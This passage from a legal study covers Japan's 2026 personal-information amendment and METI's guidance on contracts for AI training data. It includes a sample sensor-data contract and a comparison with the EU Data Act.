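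The main provisions, including both permissions and Article 30-3, take effect on a date to be set by the government, no later than 16 July 2028. Some penal provisions start on 17 January 2027. The secretariat was still working on the detailed rules in October 2026, so the chain must follow the existing consent rules for now.

The second edition of Fukuoka and Matsumura's handbook came out after the Diet had created the legal category of pseudonymised information but before that category took effect in April 2022. The newsletter's two points still hold. But a 2021 account of the APPI predates the Commission's guidance on generative AI, and it will be out of date on the exceptions to consent, the duties of contractors and the penalties once the amendment is in force.

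#### Objections to the exception

Most of the opposition concerned medical records. *「個情法」改悪* (FACTA, 2026) reported that the Japan Medical Association had called the change "extremely dangerous". Opposition parties in the upper house proposed excluding sensitive information from the exception, but the committee rejected this on 8 July. The Liberal Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and others then passed the bill, according to *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) in *Akahata*, the newspaper of the Communist Party, which voted against it.

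Critics also pointed out that a separate statute lets only accredited businesses handle medical data, while the exception is open to any business. The government answered that requiring accreditation would defeat the aim of encouraging data use, and that the exception covers only statistical work. It also declined to require hospitals to remove names in every case, because much medical data is free text. The health ministry added that the exception does not in itself release doctors from their duty of confidentiality. Hospitals will therefore have to justify each transfer separately, which may limit the exception most in medicine, where it caused the most concern.

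Nobody checks a project in advance, so much depends on enforcement afterwards. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (BUSINESS LAWYERS, 2026), the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga said that the Commission had issued only one emergency order in about 20 years because the legal threshold was so high. The amendment lowers the threshold, which Uga welcomes. But it does not let consumer groups sue on behalf of the people affected, and the new financial penalty does not cover poor data security.

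### Why consent is not a sale

Ko holds that the personal interest in data stays with the individual. Ko therefore rejects describing a member's exchange of purchase history for loyalty points as a sale, because this suggests that the member has no further say once the business has the data. Ko compares consent to a patient's agreement to treatment, which makes lawful something that might otherwise infringe the person's rights.

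Unlike a sale, which is normally complete once the goods and money have changed hands, consent to the use of data begins a continuing relationship, in which the risk to the person depends on how the business manages the data. Ko therefore thinks the business may owe its customers stronger duties than it owes strangers, similar to those of someone entrusted with another's affairs. Ko also thinks existing contract law could support these duties.

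Ko does not deny that the data has economic value. The legal scholar Katsumi Yoshida, whose work Ko discusses, accepts that a business acquires the information and its economic value in exchange for a service, but not the personal interest. Ko doubts that even the economic value of a single item passes to the business in most cases. One member's receipts are worth little until the chain combines them with millions of others, so Ko would value them by what they are worth to the business that collects and uses them.

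The APPI fits this account better than it fits a sale. The purpose limit still binds the chain after it has the records, and Article 35 lets members demand in some circumstances that the chain stop using their records. The 2026 exception needs a different justification because it allows uses the member never agreed to. The government justifies it on the ground that the resulting statistics or model no longer relate to any individual. That justification would not cover a model from which someone can recover a member's purchases.

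## Contracts that control training data

A contract can give a data holder control that no Japanese statute provides. The parties can agree what the recipient may do with the data, how long the recipient may keep it, and what happens to any model trained on it, even if the data is neither secret nor creative. In the AI volume of its guidelines, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン AI編*, METI (2018) advises anyone who wants to restrict a recipient's use of data to forbid that use expressly.

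Such terms still bind only the parties, and unfair standard terms may be void. Fukuoka adds that it is debatable whether standard terms are a contract. This matters because companies that buy data or AI services online often accept standard terms without negotiating them.

### METI's three types of contract

METI wrote its guidelines because data contracts tend to leave gaps. When the parties sign, they often don't know what the data is worth or how they will end up using it. METI divides the contracts into three types:

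- **Supply of existing data.** Both sides agree that one of them already holds the data. For example, a manufacturer sells test results that would save another company development work.
- **Joint creation.** Several parties help to produce data that did not exist before, and must decide what each may do with it.
- **Sharing through a platform.** Several businesses supply data to a platform, which stores, combines or analyses it so that they can all use it.

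A supplier can transfer data or license it. In a transfer, the supplier gives up all use of the data and normally deletes its copy, while in a licence it keeps using the data. Neither arrangement passes ownership, so only the wording of the contract determines which one it is. METI advises licensors to state that the recipient gets no permission beyond what the contract lists.

For jointly created data, METI would settle each use separately, considering factors such as each party's contribution and who owns the equipment. It generally prefers to let whoever can make the most of the data use it, and to share the profit. It provides model clauses for supply and joint creation but not for platforms, whose terms vary too much with their purpose and membership.

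A contract also has to cover the items that training produces. A developer cleans and labels raw data to make a training dataset, and training on that dataset produces parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. METI defines a trained model as a program with those parameters built in. But it warns that businesses also use the term for the dataset, the training software or the parameters alone, so a contract should define the term.

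METI thinks copyright probably does not protect parameters, because a machine sets them. A developer that holds them may therefore use them as it likes unless the contract restricts that use.

### A contract for sensor data

Suppose a company makes machines with vibration and temperature sensors. The factories that buy the machines send the readings back to the maker for maintenance. The maker hires a developer to train a model that detects faults before a machine breaks down. Their contract might contain these terms:

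| Issue | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer may use the readings only to build, test and maintain a fault-detection model for the maker's machines. |
| Other customers | The developer may offer the model to other customers, but not to the maker's named competitors for two years. |
| Rights in the model | The developer keeps its rights in the model. The maker may use the model in all its machines and have another company retrain it. |
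| Derived data | The developer may use general fault statistics to improve its methods if they reveal nothing about the maker or any factory. |
| Quality | The maker will take reasonable care to supply accurate and complete readings. |
| Lawful collection | The maker confirms that it may supply the readings for this purpose. |
| Onward transfer | The developer may not give the readings to anyone else without the maker's written consent. |
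| Audit | The maker may demand reports and inspect how the developer stores and uses the readings. |
| End of contract | The developer deletes the readings and the training dataset within 30 days. It may keep the model on the terms above. |

#### Purpose and lawful collection

The maker should check its contracts with the factories before it signs. In METI's example, a toolmaker receives a customer's sensor data "for maintenance". It may break that contract if it uses the data to improve a different machine, or if it removes the customer's secrets and gives the rest to a third party. In the maker's case, training a fault-detection model may count as maintenance, but the factories could still object to an outside developer receiving their readings.

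METI suggests a wider purpose clause that also covers improving the machines and developing new ones. To persuade customers to let third parties have their data, it suggests letting the customers check the data first, paying them a share of the proceeds, or giving them other participants' data in return.

#### Reuse and rights in the model

The maker has paid for the model and supplied valuable data, so it does not want competitors to benefit. The developer wants to sell the model more widely and keep its freedom to work for others. METI finds that arguments over who should hold the rights often stall negotiations, and recommends that the parties agree on particular uses instead.

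In a similar example from METI, a machine maker supplies images of its products to a developer, which trains a model to find scratches. METI offers three solutions. The maker could take all the rights, allow the developer limited use, or let the developer reuse the model but restrict business with named competitors for a time. The sample contract takes the last approach.

If the developer wants to keep using the readings themselves and combine them with data from rival makers, it needs each maker's permission. METI suggests that each maker could allow this only to improve a particular model and receive the updated versions in return.

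A ban on using the model is not enough to stop the developer from building on it. The developer could train it further on new data, or use its inputs and outputs to train a second model, a technique called distillation. Both produce new parameters, which the ban might not cover. METI therefore advises parties who want to restrict further training and distillation to mention them expressly in the contract.

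The maker also has to consider what it will receive. Developers usually deliver models in a form that customers cannot read or modify, and some withhold the training dataset to protect their know-how. If the developer does this, the maker's right to have another company retrain the model is of little use.

#### Derived data

If a contract does not mention derived data, METI thinks the recipient may usually use it, because the recipient's work created it. The supplier may also be able to use it, depending on factors such as the cost of collecting the original data, how secret that data was, and whether someone could reconstruct it from the derived data. Nobody can own derived data, so calling it "jointly owned" does not settle who may use it. The contract has to list what each party may do.

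Competition law limits what the maker can demand. METI warns that a supplier may be engaging in an unfair trade practice if it requires the recipient to hand over its rights in derived data or license them exclusively to the supplier. A large maker that forces a small developer to give up its rights in the model without fair payment may be abusing a superior bargaining position.

#### Quality

METI distinguishes inaccurate data, such as readings with the wrong time or unit, from incomplete data, such as readings with gaps. If the developer pays for the data, the Civil Code's rules on defective performance apply. The parties can exclude these rules, but the exclusion may fail if the maker knew of the defect or was grossly negligent. Even under the "reasonable care" clause, the maker could be liable if it made no effort to check the readings.

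The developer can rarely promise how well the model will perform on new readings, but could promise a certain detection rate on an agreed test set. METI recommends separate contracts for an initial assessment, a trial, the main development and any later training. The parties can then stop early if the readings don't predict faults.

#### Audit

Besides reports and inspections, METI suggests limiting which employees have access and storing the data separately. It also suggests fixing the sum payable for a leak in advance, because the loss is hard to calculate. If the sum is too low, the developer may find it worthwhile to break the contract and pay. A technical alternative is to put the developer's analysis server inside the supplier's factory, so that the data does not normally leave the site. This is not completely secure if the developer can access the server from outside.

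### Where the contract stops working

If the developer sells the readings to a rival in breach of the contract, the maker can sue the developer. The maker has no contractual claim against the rival, and must rely on the UCPA or tort law. The contract can still support a UCPA claim. In *データ連携のためのモデル規約 解説と論点整理*, its commentary on model terms for data-sharing platforms, METI (2024) notes that the terms on which a company supplies data are important in deciding whether the data is a trade secret or limited-provision data. For instance, a ban on onward transfer helps show that the maker supplies the readings only to selected recipients.

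Even after the readings are deleted, the model keeps what it learned from them. If the contract requires deletion only of "the data", the developer can argue that it may keep the model and use it for anyone. The maker could require deletion of the model and every version retrained or distilled from it, but would have trouble checking that the developer had complied. METI accepts that outsiders can hardly see how software works internally, and that reuse of a model is difficult to prove. It therefore suggests restricting particular dealings for a period. A sale to a named competitor is much easier to discover than copied parameters.

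The maker's position is even weaker if the developer has already licensed the model to another customer. That customer never promised to delete anything, and the UCPA usually does not cover a model that differs from the original data.

In its 2024 commentary, METI says a data recipient that breaks its contract may face a claim for damages or an injunction. But it doubts that contracts alone can prevent misuse. Suppliers can rarely see everything a recipient does, and leaked data seldom regains its value. The threat of a claim deters a recipient only if the recipient would lose more than it gains by breaking the contract, and if the supplier pursues breaches. METI therefore considers technical controls especially important, though these may stop working once a recipient can download the data.

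### Forbidding training that copyright law permits

A ban on training with sensor readings does not usually conflict with the Copyright Act, because copyright rarely protects the readings. But if the maker also supplies its repair manuals and forbids the developer to train a model on them, the ban may conflict with the Act, because the manuals are copyright works and Article 30-4 would often allow the training without the maker's permission.

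The argument for enforcing the ban is freedom of contract. METI's data guidelines start from the principle that parties may agree on anything that does not violate public policy or mandatory law. Article 30-4 prevents the maker from relying on copyright, but it does not entitle the developer to receive the manuals. Since the maker could have refused to supply them at all, it should be able to supply them on conditions.

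The argument against enforcing such clauses is that the legislature allowed this use because it does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. If every copyright owner could forbid it in standard terms, the exception would achieve little. A METI study group took this view in 2022 and thought there was a considerable possibility that such clauses were void as contrary to public policy.

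The second argument is strongest for published works whose owners impose a ban through standard terms. It is weaker for confidential manuals supplied under a negotiated contract, where the ban also protects the maker's secrets. Even if the ban is valid, breaking it is a breach of contract and not in itself copyright infringement. The ban also doesn't bind a developer who obtained the manuals elsewhere and never agreed to it.

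### How companies use data contracts

Few companies had standard data contracts when METI began work on the guidelines. Toshiya Watanabe, Yuri Hirai, Masami Akutsu and colleagues (2018) surveyed Japanese firms for the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) in *企業において発生するデータの管理と活用に関する研究*. They approached 6,278 firms between September and November 2017 and received 562 valid replies. Of the 542 firms that answered a question about templates for data-use contracts, 373 had none and 122 had one they used well. About 30 per cent of firms reported concrete results from using data, such as higher sales or lower costs, and 35 per cent had no results yet.

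Watanabe and colleagues concluded that using templates well was important for getting results, but their survey is weak evidence for this. Only 9 per cent of the firms replied, most respondents came from a list of Japan's largest patent applicants, and firms assessed their own success. The survey also covered a single period, so it cannot show whether templates improve results or whether firms that already do well with data are more likely to write templates. It provides little evidence about AI contracts in particular, because only 9.3 per cent of firms used deep learning or similarly advanced analysis in the business where they had made most progress with data.

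METI's 2019 guidelines had no model clauses for platforms, but its 2024 model terms cover them. Their first case is a system for tracing car batteries through the supply chain, partly in response to the EU's battery regulation. Every company that supplies or uses data signs up with the platform's operator, so the same terms can bind companies that never negotiated with each other. Whether a supplier can itself sue another member that misuses its data depends on how the operator structures the contracts. METI adds that members that depend on the others for business may also obey the terms for fear of exclusion.

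In February 2025, METI published a checklist for AI contracts that reflects the spread of generative AI. The 2018 AI volume focused on a developer building a model for one client. The checklist also covers companies that use a general-purpose AI service or have one customised. Under the checklist, these companies should check what the provider may do with the data they enter, including whether it may train on the data, and what rights they have in the output. If the machine maker's engineers paste readings into a chatbot, the answers depend on the service's terms, which the maker may have had no chance to negotiate.

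### Access rights in the EU and Japan

In the sensor example, the factories have no automatic right to the readings from their own machines. METI notes that in Japan a company with access to data generally has no legal duty to provide it to others. A factory that wants the readings must obtain that right by contract, ideally before it buys the machine.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to access the data. A factory in the EU can demand, free of charge, the readings that the product's maker can readily obtain, and can have the maker send them to a third party, such as a rival developer. The maker may use non-personal readings itself only under a contract with the factory. In Japan, the maker generally needs no such contract.

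The Data Act also bars the factory and the rival developer from using the readings to develop a competing machine, although they may use them for a competing repair service. The access right does not cover information that the maker has derived through substantial further investment, so the factory could not use that right to demand the trained model. Unfair terms on data access and use do not bind a business if another business imposed them unilaterally. These rules also apply to Japanese makers that sell connected machines in the EU.

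Japan's Basic Act on the Advancement of Public and Private Sector Data Utilisation, passed in 2016, sets out government policy but gives factories no comparable claim. In June 2025 the government adopted a basic policy on data use that envisaged further legislation.
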